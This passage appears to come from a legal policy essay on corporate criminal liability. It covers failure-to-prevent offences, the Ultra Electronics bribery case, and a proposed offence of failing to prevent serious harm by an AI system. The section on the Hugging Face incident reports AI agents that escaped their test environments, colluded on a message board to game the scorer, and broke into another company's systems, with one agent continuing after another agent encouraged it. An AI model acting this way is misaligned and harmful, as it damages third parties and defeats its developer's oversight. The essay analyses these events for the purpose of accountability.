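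The SFO is also trying to hear about cases sooner. In October 2026 it gave company boards a direct line to its head of legal services to speed up settlement talks, and the government confirmed plans to pay whistleblowers the same day (Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*).

### Which procedures are enough?

After 15 years of the bribery offence, there is still no judgment that explains which procedures are adequate. In a settlement, the company accepts that its procedures were inadequate, so the judge does not have to decide the point. The jury in Skansen's case did decide it, but gave no reasons. The verdict suggests that a small firm cannot rely on general honesty policies, but it does not show what a suitable policy would have contained.

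The published cases also leave out the companies that prevention law may have helped most. Prosecutors should not charge a company if they think its procedures were good enough, and they rarely explain that decision publicly. Companies can therefore study a handful of bad programmes in detail but hardly any good ones.

The Ultra case is still useful as a list of things to avoid. Any company can check whether its risk scores are out of date or whether its staff complete approval forms after the event. The case is much less useful for judging how many checks are enough, or when a company may reasonably accept a remaining risk.

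### Whether companies changed their conduct

If the threat of prosecution has stopped companies from paying bribes, the small number of cases matters less. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 praised the Act highly and considered the failure-to-prevent offence particularly effective, though it criticised slow investigations and wanted better guidance for small companies. It relied largely on testimony from lawyers, officials and businesses, who can describe new policies but cannot measure how many bribes were prevented.

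In a 2015 government survey of 500 small and medium-sized exporters, about two thirds knew of the Bribery Act or its corporate offence, and about four in ten said they had introduced prevention procedures. This is evidence that the law reached many companies with no compliance department, but the survey did not measure bribery. Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* reports that many organisations have strengthened their anti-fraud controls, which might mean better supervision of sales staff or only more written policy.

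Stefan Zeume's *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017) found that British companies operating in very corrupt countries lost market value when the Act was passed, and afterwards expanded there more slowly than similar companies from continental Europe. Investors and managers evidently expected the law to matter. But some companies may have avoided these countries without becoming more honest where they stayed. The Act also reformed the ordinary bribery offences, so the failure-to-prevent offence alone cannot explain these results.

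Ultra adopted a written policy on agents long before it changed how it did business. It introduced the policy in January 2012, and its joint venture began paying the Omani consultant that May. After the takeover, while the SFO was still investigating, Ultra set out to end all its old joint ventures and drastically reduced the number of agents it used. Using fewer agents leaves fewer people who could pay bribes for the company, even if nobody reads the policy.

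Spotlight on Corruption doubts that Ultra's penalty will deter other defence companies, which could treat such sums as a cost of doing business. The penalty was about 1.5 times the profit Ultra had hoped to make. Suppose a company profits from bribery and, if caught, surrenders the profit and pays a penalty of 1.5 times that amount. Bribery would still make money on average as long as the chance of being caught was below 40 per cent. This leaves out legal costs and lost contracts, which could matter more than the penalty, but 40 per cent is a very high detection rate for a secret crime.

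### What carries over to AI developers

Ultra's mistake with the corruption index could easily happen at an AI company. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test. The testers switch to a harder test, on which even the most dangerous models score 30, and nobody changes the threshold. No model then triggers the extra safeguards, but the framework looks as strict as before to an outsider who reads it.

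Retrospective approval would be just as damaging, because a safety assessment that a developer's staff sign after the model is on sale proves only that someone wanted the file to be complete. An engineer who asks whether a test environment is really disconnected from the internet also needs the power to delay the test until someone answers.

The incentive to report early could also be valuable, because a developer will often be the first to know that its agent has done something dangerous. Under the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025), a company that promptly reports itself and cooperates fully can normally expect to be invited to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement. Parliament would have to extend these agreements beyond economic crimes to offer developers the same incentive over corporate manslaughter or hacking.

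If it did, large developers would probably copy Ultra's argument that a conviction would harm the public. A company whose models help to run hospitals and government departments could make that argument at least as well as an arms manufacturer. A developer would have a weaker case for saying it had become a different company. Ultra's problem lay largely with its managers and agents, most of whom a new owner could replace, but a developer that dismissed its whole board might still be selling the model that caused the harm.

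Failure-to-prevent offences have succeeded against bribery partly because a company can ban bribes completely and knows roughly how to enforce the ban, by checking agents and controlling payments. A developer cannot sensibly promise that a general-purpose model will never help anyone do harm. It has to decide how much risk to accept, often relying on safeguards that nobody fully understands, so a jury would find it much harder to decide whether its procedures were reasonable.

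Bribery also involves people who know about it, and they may fall out. Ultra's troubles became public partly because an associate thought it owed him money. When an AI agent goes wrong, there may be no accomplice with a grievance, and investigators may depend on the developer's monitoring and logs. Reasonable prevention under an AI offence would therefore need to include record-keeping.

Setting the fine as a multiple of profit, as in bribery cases, would work badly for AI developers. It makes sense for bribery because profit is the motive and the company usually knows how much it hoped to make. But a developer might save only £100,000 by skipping a safety test that would have prevented a hundred deaths, and tripling that saving would produce a fine of £300,000.

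## Making a developer answer for what its AI system does

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, yet most ways of convicting a company require somebody to have committed one. Senior manager attribution requires a guilty manager, and a failure-to-prevent offence requires an associated person to have committed the underlying offence. If an AI agent does something that would be a crime for a human, and nobody at the company intended it or knew about it, prosecutors can use neither route. Corporate manslaughter does not require a guilty individual, but it applies only when someone dies.

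In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission warns of gaps where "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025). One of its examples, described in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, is a company whose AI system writes to investors without any human checking the messages. If a message is false, the employees did not know that the company was making a false statement. Recklessness is also hard to prove, because nobody may have foreseen that particular risk.

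Prosecutors have so far looked to charge the person most directly involved. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and later prosecuted the woman whose job was to sit in the car and monitor it. An AI agent running overnight in a data centre may have nobody monitoring it whom they could charge.

### The Hugging Face incident

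In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

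OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. They came from METR, which tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026). Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

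Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. Many already had the answer they needed, and OpenAI found that the extra effort did not improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July the agents' activity crashed part of the company's research infrastructure. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intrusion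 had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

Suppose a British company had been in OpenAI's position. The English hacking offences require the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. On OpenAI's account, no manager knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until after it had begun stopping the tests, so no senior manager would be guilty. No failure-to-prevent offence covers hacking, and no associated person had hacked anything. Corporate manslaughter would not apply because nobody died. Prosecutors would therefore have had no offence to charge, unless a manager had discovered the intrusion and let it continue.

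Hugging Face could have brought a civil claim against OpenAI, but Slabe points out that it chose to work with OpenAI on repairing the damage. A smaller company that depends on good relations with large developers may often make the same choice. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had also entered outside systems during tests.

### What AI statutes punish

The main statutes on advanced AI punish companies for breaking rules about safety and disclosure, mostly with civil penalties. California's 2025 statute allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. New York's allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model can face an administrative fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover,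 whichever is higher. None of these laws makes it a crime for a developer to fail to prevent its system from doing serious harm.

The new American state statutes arguably did not require a report of the Hugging Face incident, according to an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that Slabe cites. Alabama instead used its consumer protection laws to demand documents from OpenAI in August 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require incident reports and independent audits, but Slabe objects that reporting rules only reveal what happened and do not condemn it.

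Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 created criminal offences aimed at AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material and intimate images. According to Osborne Clarke, the offences apply to companies as well as individuals. The purpose of such a tool is illegal, so a court does not have to decide how safe it should have been. That approach would not work for a general-purpose model, which most people use lawfully.

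### Treating the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would keep the existing crimes but change whose conduct can make a company liable. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes that a company should be liable for some of its algorithms as if they were human employees. The rule would cover an algorithm if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it.

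The argument for making developers answer for their AI systems extends the usual justification for making employers answer for their staff. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, argues that companies control their employees, profit from their work and are best placed to correct them, and that the same is true of their software. Making the AI a legal person would not help much, because it has no body to imprison and no money to pay a fine. Diamantis also warns (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that if corporate liability continues to depend only on misconduct by employees, automation will increasingly protect companies from it.

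Even if an AI's act counts as the company's act, a court must still decide whether the company had the intention or knowledge that an offence requires. Diamantis, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, takes a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include aids such as a calculator and applies it to companies and their algorithms. Under this approach, courts would infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms caused it. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, has since proposed formal measures of what a company knows when it relies on AI.

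The idea works best for an AI that keeps committing a familiar crime. The home insulation company's sales agent, for example, learned to promise customers a grant that did not exist. If it did this in thousands of conversations, and only when a customer was hesitating, a court could reasonably infer that the company was obtaining money by deception. But the frequency of a behaviour may not show why it happens. A lending algorithm might reject one ethnic group more often because of a flaw in its data, and counting the rejections would not distinguish this from deliberate discrimination.

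After a mass shooting at Florida State University, Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was liable for information that its chatbot had given the attacker. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general saying that "if that bot were a person", it would face a murder charge. Diamantis's rule would let a court treat the chatbot as an employee when deciding whether OpenAI was liable, but the prosecution would still have to show that the company had the necessary state of mind.

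Slabe makes three objections. Under the American rule that a company answers for its employees' crimes, the quality of its safeguards does not affect its guilt. A pattern may be hard to prove. And prosecutors would still have to fit what the AI did into the definition of an existing crime.

The second objection looks strong after the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, it suggests retraining the model without parts of the data to see how its behaviour changes. Few police forces could do this. The agents' written reasoning might be more direct evidence than a pattern, but some agents attacked while others refused, and a court would have to decide which of them represented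 the company's state of mind.

The first objection matters less in Britain. English courts do not make employers vicariously liable for crimes that require fault, so treating an AI as an ordinary employee would achieve little by itself. Parliament could instead treat it as an associated person under the failure-to-prevent offences. The company could then use the reasonable procedures defence, so its safeguards would again affect whether it was liable. This change would be modest but useful for fraud, because it would close the gap that protects the insulation company. It would not help with hacking or deaths unless Parliament also added the relevant crimes to the list of underlying offences.

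Diamantis (2023) considers the problem unsolved. *Vicarious Liability for AI* sets out criteria for a good rule on harm caused by algorithms and finds that most available models fail them.

### The House of Lords chatbot offences

Britain nearly created a much broader set of offences in spring 2026. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed them as amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. The Lords approved the amendment on terrorism and public safety by 203 votes to 148, de Wolfe reported for LBC.

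The amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced certain content, including tactics for terrorism or other violence. It would also have been a crime to supply a chatbot without assessing this risk, or to identify the risk and release the chatbot without taking steps to manage it. An individual could have gone to prison for up to five years. Related amendments covered content harmful to children, such as encouragement of suicide, and chatbots that misled children into thinking they were talking to a human.

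Kidron argued that families had nowhere to turn. The regulator, Ofcom, had no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police had "no perpetrator to pursue" because a chatbot is not a person. She also cited tests in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan violent attacks.

The government preferred to regulate chatbots under the Online Safety Act 2023, which already requires online services to deal with illegal content. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told the Commons on 14 April that this would be more effective and proportionate than criminal law, according to Parallel Parliament. She added that the Lords' definition of a chatbot would miss some dangerous products, including image generators. Earlier in the debate, the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage had objected that the government's plan was too narrow because it dealt with harm only after the event. She compared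 this to designing an aircraft and considering its safety features only after it had crashed.

The Commons rejected the offences. When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron asked the house to insist on them and lost by 115 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* instead lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, and section 249 requires them to report on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* mistakenly states that the Act created the chatbot offence.

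Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reasons and Amendments* (2026) records the government's further argument that the offences would not apply overseas. This was a problem with the drafting more than with criminal law, since Parliament can make an offence apply to foreign companies, as it did for corporate manslaughter. Collecting a fine from a company with no British assets would be harder, but a regulator would have the same difficulty.

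The government's better argument was that the offences could catch people acting in good faith. The part about producing prohibited content had no defence of reasonable precautions and did not require anyone to suffer harm. A company could have spent years making its chatbot safe and still committed a crime because of one bad answer among billions. Courts often read a fault requirement into serious offences that do not mention one, but it was uncertain whether they would do so here, or what the requirement would be.

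The duties to assess and manage risks before release were easier to justify. They made a company liable for its own failures before anyone was hurt, and a prosecutor would not have had to prove anything about the system's state of mind.

Neither invented case would have fitted the offences perfectly. In the misuse case, the model supplied tactics for real violence, so the developer could have been guilty as soon as the conversation took place, even if the man had never used the gas. In the hospital case, the agent attacked a computer network but gave no prohibited advice. The new power to regulate AI services may not cover this case either, because a company's internal test is probably not an internet service within the meaning of the Act.

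### A model clause

Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who previously worked on workplace manslaughter law in Australia, published his proposal a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The proposal copies the structure of failure to prevent fraud but doesn't require an underlying offence. The prosecution would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system had caused harm above a certain threshold. The company would then have to prove that it took reasonable precautions.

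Slabe argues that this approach lets the law treat the AI's conduct as the act and judge the company's fault by the precautions it took. Congress has already made some corporate compliance failures criminal in themselves. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about its failure to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering.

A British version could read as follows:

> **Failure to prevent serious harm by an AI system**
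>
> (1) A company commits an offence if an AI system that it developed and deployed causes, or materially contributes to, serious harm in the United Kingdom.
>
> (2) A company deploys a system if it supplies it, publishes it or uses it internally, including in training and testing.
>
> (3) Serious harm means death, serious injury, serious disruption of an essential service, or financial loss of more than £10 million.
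>
> (4) The prosecution does not have to prove that the system or any person intended or foresaw the harm. A system can contribute to harm that a user causes deliberately.
>
> (5) The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, assisting or encouraging such harm.
>
> (6) The penalty is a fine.

Slabe does not specify the threshold, so the kinds of harm and the £10 million figure in subsection (3) are only examples. The second sentence of subsection (4) settles another point he leaves unclear. He describes the harm in one place as something the system "caused" and in another as something it caused or materially contributed to, a difference that would decide the misuse case.

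### The two invented cases under the clause

The developer would probably be convicted in the hospital case. Its agent shut down a hospital, which is an essential service, and internal testing counts as deployment. The prosecution could rely on the disruption alone, so it would not need to prove that either patient would have lived with prompt treatment. It would still have to prove that the disruption caused the deaths if it wanted the judge to sentence the company for them.

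The developer would then have to justify its precautions, even though its engineers had reported an escape from the same test environment a month earlier and the head of testing had kept to the schedule. It would not matter whether she was part of senior management or whether the breach was gross, the two issues most likely to prevent a corporate manslaughter conviction.

The result could be different without the earlier warning. Suppose the company had used two independent barriers, paid outsiders to try to get past them and monitored the test continuously. Suppose too that the agent got past both barriers through flaws no expert had known about, and that an engineer stopped the test when the alarm went off after four minutes, but the hospital's system had already crashed. A jury might well decide that the company had done everything reasonable.

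In the misuse case, the AI model corrected mistakes that the poisoner could not fix himself, and so materially contributed to nine deaths. A corporate manslaughter prosecution would probably fail because the developer owed strangers no duty of care and the poisoner chose to kill. The model clause removes both obstacles, so the jury would consider whether it was reasonable to sell an AI model whose safeguards a persistent user could get round.

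That would be a close question. If every available safeguard had the same weakness, the developer could argue that no better one existed. The prosecution would reply that the company could have watched for persistent users, since the man needed several weeks. The developer's defence would be weak if it had never looked at repeated attempts to get help with poison gas, but much better if it had suspended his account twice and he had returned under a false name.

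### What harm should count

The Hugging Face incident might not have been an offence under the clause even if it had happened in Britain. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, but nobody was injured and no essential service failed, so the case would depend on whether the loss exceeded £10 million. Hugging Face might have good commercial reasons not to publicise its losses, and a developer that helped its victim recover quickly could keep the loss below the threshold.

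Lowering the threshold to £100,000 would probably solve this problem, but it would also turn ordinary business mistakes into potential crimes, because an AI system that gave a few customers the wrong price could easily cost that much. Parliament could instead add unauthorised access to another organisation's computers to the list of serious harms, however small the financial loss. This would bring back part of the definition of a crime, which Slabe wanted to avoid, but only the physical part. The prosecution would have to prove that the agent got in without permission, but not that the agent knew this.

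The clause also has to deal with small losses that add up. If an AI system cheats a million people out of £20 each, the total is £20 million, although no victim has lost much. Adding the losses together makes sense when they come from the same fault, but less sense when a general-purpose model has made thousands of unrelated mistakes over several years.

### Internal use

Slabe would define deployment to include internal use. Otherwise, the offence would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face incident, because that model had no customers. The definition has to cover training as well as testing, because the agents first found ways to communicate and reach the internet during training.

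Developers could object that they test dangerous abilities for safety reasons. To find out whether a model can break into computers, they have to let it try, often with some of its usual restrictions removed. OpenAI gave this as its reason for using fewer safeguards in these tests than in its products. If testing could lead to a conviction, a developer might test less and know less about the models it sells.

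But a developer can remove a model's reluctance to attack and still watch what it does. OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring would not have spoiled the test of the agents' abilities. A developer that skipped the test would also have a poor defence if the model later hurt someone, so the offence gives it reason to test and to do so carefully.

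### Developers, deployers and modified models

Under Slabe's definition, a company is guilty only if it both developed and deployed the system. Suppose a bank builds a payments agent on another company's model, gives it unlimited access to customers' accounts and turns off the alerts. The bank deployed the agent but may not have developed it, and the model's developer did not grant the access or turn off the alerts. It would be better to cover any company that developed *or* deployed the system and to judge each one on the precautions within its control. The developer would have to show that it had tested the model and warned customers about its weaknesses. The bank would have to explain the unlimited access. Each would have to prove its own defence, so blaming the other would not be enough.

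A company can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, and this can remove the model's safeguards. Whoever fine-tunes a model should count as a developer of the new version. The original developer should remain responsible only for what it could reasonably have anticipated and prevented.

This would matter most for models that anyone can download. The developer cannot withdraw these models or monitor their users after publication, so it has to take almost all its precautions beforehand. If people can cheaply remove a safeguard, a careful developer would test whether the model is safe enough to publish even with the safeguard removed. The law would also have to specify the date as of which a court judges those precautions. It would be unfair to convict a company in 2030 because in 2026 it did not anticipate a technique invented in 2029. The clause applies only to companies,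 so it would not cover an anonymous individual who published a dangerous version.

### What precautions would be reasonable

The six principles in the guidance on fraud and bribery would be a starting point. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident suggests how they might apply to tests of AI agents.

| Principle | What a developer might do | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level commitment | Give named people the power to stop a test, and accept the delay | It has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it |
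| Risk assessment | Ask what an agent could reach if it ignored its instructions, and ask again for each stronger model | Agents had found routes to the internet in training, weeks before the attack |
| Proportionate procedures | Use several barriers, so that one flaw does not let an agent out | It has since added controls so that one breach should not give access to the internet |
| Due diligence | Check outside software, testing companies and business customers | Agents exploited unknown flaws in another company's software |
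| Communication | Get warnings to the people who can act on them | The leaders who handled July's first security problem did not know about the message board |
| Monitoring and review | Monitor tests as closely as products | Its monitors were not running on these tests |

In its defence, OpenAI could point out that it had tested the isolated environment before using it, and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. But it has accepted that some early signs should have led to a faster response. The outside investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, so the evidence that would matter most to a jury comes almost entirely from the company.

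Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Even the best available precautions would not necessarily be reasonable. If nobody can reliably contain an agent, a jury might decide that the only reasonable precaution was to postpone the test. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident to improve security. A company that carried on would need to explain why the test was worth the remaining risk to other people.

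### How far a developer's responsibility should go

People use general-purpose models for almost everything, including crimes. If a model has a billion users and one in ten million uses it to help commit serious violence, that is 100 people. A developer might have to defend its precautions in court each time, even if the model had only translated a timetable or explained how a lock works. The Taskforce that studied civil liability for AI compared developers with knife manufacturers to avoid this result.

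The words "materially contributes" provide some protection, but they need a definition. Parliament could require that the system made the harm substantially easier to cause than ordinary public sources would have. Translating a timetable would not qualify, but finding the mistake in someone's method for making poison gas probably would. Developers could prepare for this test by comparing what people can do with and without a model before they release it.

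The disadvantage is that prosecutors would again have to prove what would have happened otherwise, which would be difficult if the poisoner was dead or refused to explain what he already knew. This is still better than an offence with no limit, and the problem would hardly arise in cases like the hospital's, where the AI acted by itself.

### A defence made of paperwork

Ultra Electronics had anti-bribery policies that its staff did not follow, and an AI developer could just as easily have an impressive safety framework that its staff ignore. Writing a framework costs less than delaying a product, especially for a company whose own models can write it.

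The model clause offers some protection against compliance that exists only on paper, because a case starts with a real failure. The jury would know which safeguard had not worked and could ask when anyone last tested it, who received the results and what changed afterwards. A developer could not answer those questions with a folder of signed risk assessments. Requiring due diligence as well as precautions also makes it harder for a developer to rely on a policy it never put into practice.

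But most jurors could not tell whether a test of an AI agent was rigorous without relying on experts, many of whom might have worked for the defendant or its competitors. Published standards from a regulator would help, provided that a company could not secure an acquittal just by completing a checklist. Slabe expects few convictions in any case, and thinks the main benefit would be to change how the industry behaves. The record of existing offences supports his prediction about convictions, but the evidence that such offences change behaviour is much weaker.

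### Conviction without a crime

In a fraud case, the company has to defend its procedures only after the prosecution has proved that somebody working for it was dishonest. The model clause starts with harm, which may have happened without anybody doing anything wrong. If the company then failed to persuade the jurors that its precautions were probably reasonable, they would have to convict it of an offence connected with people's deaths.

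Slabe describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. He rejects strict criminal liability because it would convict even companies that could prove they had done everything right, which would weaken the meaning of a conviction. He also wants to avoid deterring useful work, and thinks a responsible developer "would have little to worry about".

This is too optimistic while experts disagree about which precautions are reasonable. A careful company could lose because its evidence was complicated, or because a jury that knew the outcome thought the danger had been obvious. But workplace safety law puts a similar burden on employers even when someone has died, and a developer, like an employer, chose the risky activity and holds most of the evidence.

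Parliament could make the offence fairer by giving it a milder name and a lower penalty than manslaughter. A conviction for failing to prevent serious harm implies less guilt, and should carry a smaller fine when the prosecution has not proved gross negligence. Parliament could also place only an evidential burden on the company, so that the prosecution would have to disprove the defence. This would better protect innocent companies, but a developer with poor records might benefit from the resulting doubt unless the defence also required proper logs.

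## Whether managers should answer in person

The model clause would fine an AI developer but would not punish the people who run it. The 2007 Act also punishes only the organisation, so an executive whose decision led to deaths may lose only some of the value of their shares. Campaigners wanted prison sentences for such executives long before anyone thought of applying the Act to AI. Their case seems stronger when the company could easily afford the guideline's largest fine.

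### Why an executive cannot be an accessory

Someone who helps or encourages a crime is normally guilty of it too, as an accessory. Under section 18 of the 2007 Act, however, no individual can be guilty of aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring corporate manslaughter, or of the separate offences of encouraging or assisting it. A chief executive who ordered the practice that makes the company guilty is still not guilty of corporate manslaughter. Senior manager attribution does not change this, because it makes a company liable for its managers' crimes and does not make managers liable for the company's.

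Two parliamentary committees objected to this while the bill was in draft. They saw a gap where a director had contributed to the company's offence but the evidence fell short of individual manslaughter. They suggested up to 14 years in prison for such directors, though they did not want to punish every director of a convicted company. The government refused in a 2006 reply published by UK Parliament. It argued that an accessory would have to know about the overall pattern of failure, realise that it might be grossly negligent and support it anyway, and that prosecutors could probably charge such a person with manslaughter already. If mere neglect were enough, the law would set a lower threshold for the individual than for the company.

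This explains why the ordinary rule on accessories fits badly, but it does not deal with the directors the committees were worried about, whose fault was serious but not bad enough for manslaughter. The government left them to health and safety law. Tombs, in his Open University article, gives a less flattering explanation of section 18. He writes that widespread business opposition to the law became muted only after the government inserted the exemption.

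### What prosecutors can still charge

Individuals can still commit gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecution must prove, among other things, that the defendant personally owed the victim a duty of care. Gordons' *HSE Prosecution* (2025) reports a sentence of ten and a half years for the owner of a paddleboarding company after four people drowned on a flooded river. The owner was not suitably qualified to lead the tour. The CPS thinks individual charges are most likely to be appropriate when, as in this case, the company is small and one person's work is a large part of the business.

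Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is easier to use. If a company commits a health and safety offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, or because of that person's neglect, the officer is guilty as well. Nobody needs to have died, and ordinary neglect is enough. The maximum sentence is two years. *Is the Net of Corporate Criminal Liability Expanding?* (Field and Jones, 2015) reports that prosecutions under section 37 rose by about 400 per cent in five years, to 30 or 40 directors a year. But the section applies only when the company has broken health and safety law, which may not cover a developer based entirely abroad.

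A court that convicts someone of a serious offence connected with managing a company can also disqualify them from running companies for up to 15 years. This could end a British builder's career, but it would matter much less to a Californian executive, who could probably keep their job.

### How often individuals are punished

Northumbria University looked at the first 25 convictions for corporate manslaughter, up to April 2017. In 13 of these cases, prosecutors charged individuals with manslaughter but did not pursue the charges. Courts convicted a director or manager of manslaughter in only two cases, but convicted directors of health and safety offences in ten. They disqualified directors in five cases. The table compares some of these outcomes with a later case, Alutrade.

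| Company | Company's fine for manslaughter | Manslaughter charge against an individual | Individual's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Sweepers, 2014 | £8,000 | Not pursued after guilty pleas | Director: £183,000 fine, disqualified for 5 years |
| Peter Mawson, 2015 | £200,000 | Replaced by section 37 | Owner: 8 months, suspended, and unpaid work |
| Huntley Mount, 2015 | £150,000 | Apparently dropped | Director: 8 months in prison, disqualified for 10 years |
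| CAV Aerospace, 2015 | £600,000 | None recorded | None |
| Sherwood Rise, 2016 | £300,000 | Director convicted | 3 years 2 months in prison, disqualified for 8 years |
| Bilston Skips, 2016 | £600,000 | Manager convicted | 2 years, suspended, disqualified for 10 years |
| Alutrade, 2022 | £2 million | Replaced by section 37 | Three people: fines of £2,600 to £15,000 |

Mobile Sweepers had almost no assets, so the court could punish its director much more heavily than the company. At CAV Aerospace, managers at the Cambridge site repeatedly warned senior management about dangerous stacks of metal in the three years before one fell on a worker. The company rejected some obvious solutions because of their cost. The warnings helped to convict the company, but Northumbria University records no proceedings against anyone who received them.

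John Rimington, who ran the Health and Safety Executive, said in 1990 that courts struggled to connect "top executives to the blood on the shopfloor", according to the campaigning magazine Hazards.

### Trading a company's plea for its directors

In April 2012 Lion Steel offered to plead guilty to corporate manslaughter if prosecutors dropped the charges against its three directors. The prosecutors refused, and the directors went on trial first. After three weeks of prosecution evidence, Judge Gilbart ruled that two of them had no case to answer on manslaughter, and said that the case against one should never have been brought. The company then pleaded guilty in July, the prosecution offered no evidence on the remaining charges, and all three directors were acquitted, which was roughly the outcome Lion Steel had offered in April.

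Other companies have made similar bargains. According to Northumbria University, the prospect of such deals, along with lower fines, probably explains why about two thirds of the convicted companies pleaded guilty. In the Alutrade case, Crown Office Chambers reports, prosecutors accepted the company's plea and replaced the individuals' manslaughter charges with safety charges that did not allege their failings had caused the death.

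Tombs thinks that prosecutors have sacrificed individual liability to convict companies, letting any guilty directors escape. In three of the first four cases, prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against directors or did not bring them. He also cites lawyers who raise a different objection and describe the charges against directors as "bait". A director who is afraid of prison has a strong reason to make the company plead guilty, even if it has a good defence. The Lion Steel case supports the second objection more than the first, because the evidence against two of the company's directors was so weak.

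The conflict of interest would be worse at a large AI developer. The director of a small firm often owns it, so he or she pays for the plea bargain through the company's fine. At a developer with outside investors, executives could avoid prison through a company plea that costs those investors hundreds of millions of pounds. If prosecutors charge executives personally, directors who face no charges should decide how the company pleads.

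### Australian workplace manslaughter

Every Australian state and territory now has an offence of industrial or workplace manslaughter, according to Gadens' *Industrial manslaughter conviction highlights risks in non routine work*. The maximum prison sentence is 25 years in Victoria and New South Wales, 20 years in Queensland, and life in the Northern Territory. The maximum fine for companies in Victoria is more than A$19 million, according to Spain and Kolovos.

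The Victorian offence would make it easier to convict executives than British manslaughter does, for two reasons. An officer can be convicted for breaching the company's duty to the victim, so the prosecution does not have to prove a separate personal duty. The conduct must fall far short of reasonable care, but a high risk of serious injury or illness is enough, whereas the British offence requires an obvious risk of death. Employees who are not officers cannot commit the Victorian offence.

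Victoria's first case nevertheless resembled the typical British one. The sole director of a stonemasonry company was driving a forklift when it tipped over and killed a subcontractor. WorkSafe Victoria's *Workplace manslaughter fine more than doubled to $3 million on appeal* (2025) reports that the company's fine rose from A$1.3 million to A$3 million. Prosecutors charged the director under another section, which applies when a company's offence is attributable to an officer's failure to take reasonable care, as Milionis and McCrae explain. He received a two-year community order with 200 hours of unpaid work and a forklift course. The prosecution also appealed his sentence, though the judges found it lenient but within the permissible range, according to Hamilton Locke's *Financial penalty more than doubled for the first company to be convicted*.

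Individuals have gone to prison under these laws. In 2022 a Queensland court sentenced the owner of a small repair business to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months, because a generator fell from his forklift and killed a man. Courts have imposed the biggest fines on companies alone. A Queensland mining contractor received a A$7 million fine in May 2026 after a roof collapse (HR Legal, *Queensland Records First Industrial Manslaughter Conviction*, 2026), and a Victorian bakery company received a A$3.4 million fine the next month (WorkSafe Victoria, *Bakery fined record $3.4 million for workplace manslaughter*, 2026).

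WSWS (2026), a socialist news site critical of these laws, counts only six convictions nationally and says safety has not improved. It reports 180 deaths at work in 2025. These figures show that a long maximum sentence has not made prosecutions common, but several of the laws are too new for the figures to show whether the threat of prison works.

### Dotterweich and Park

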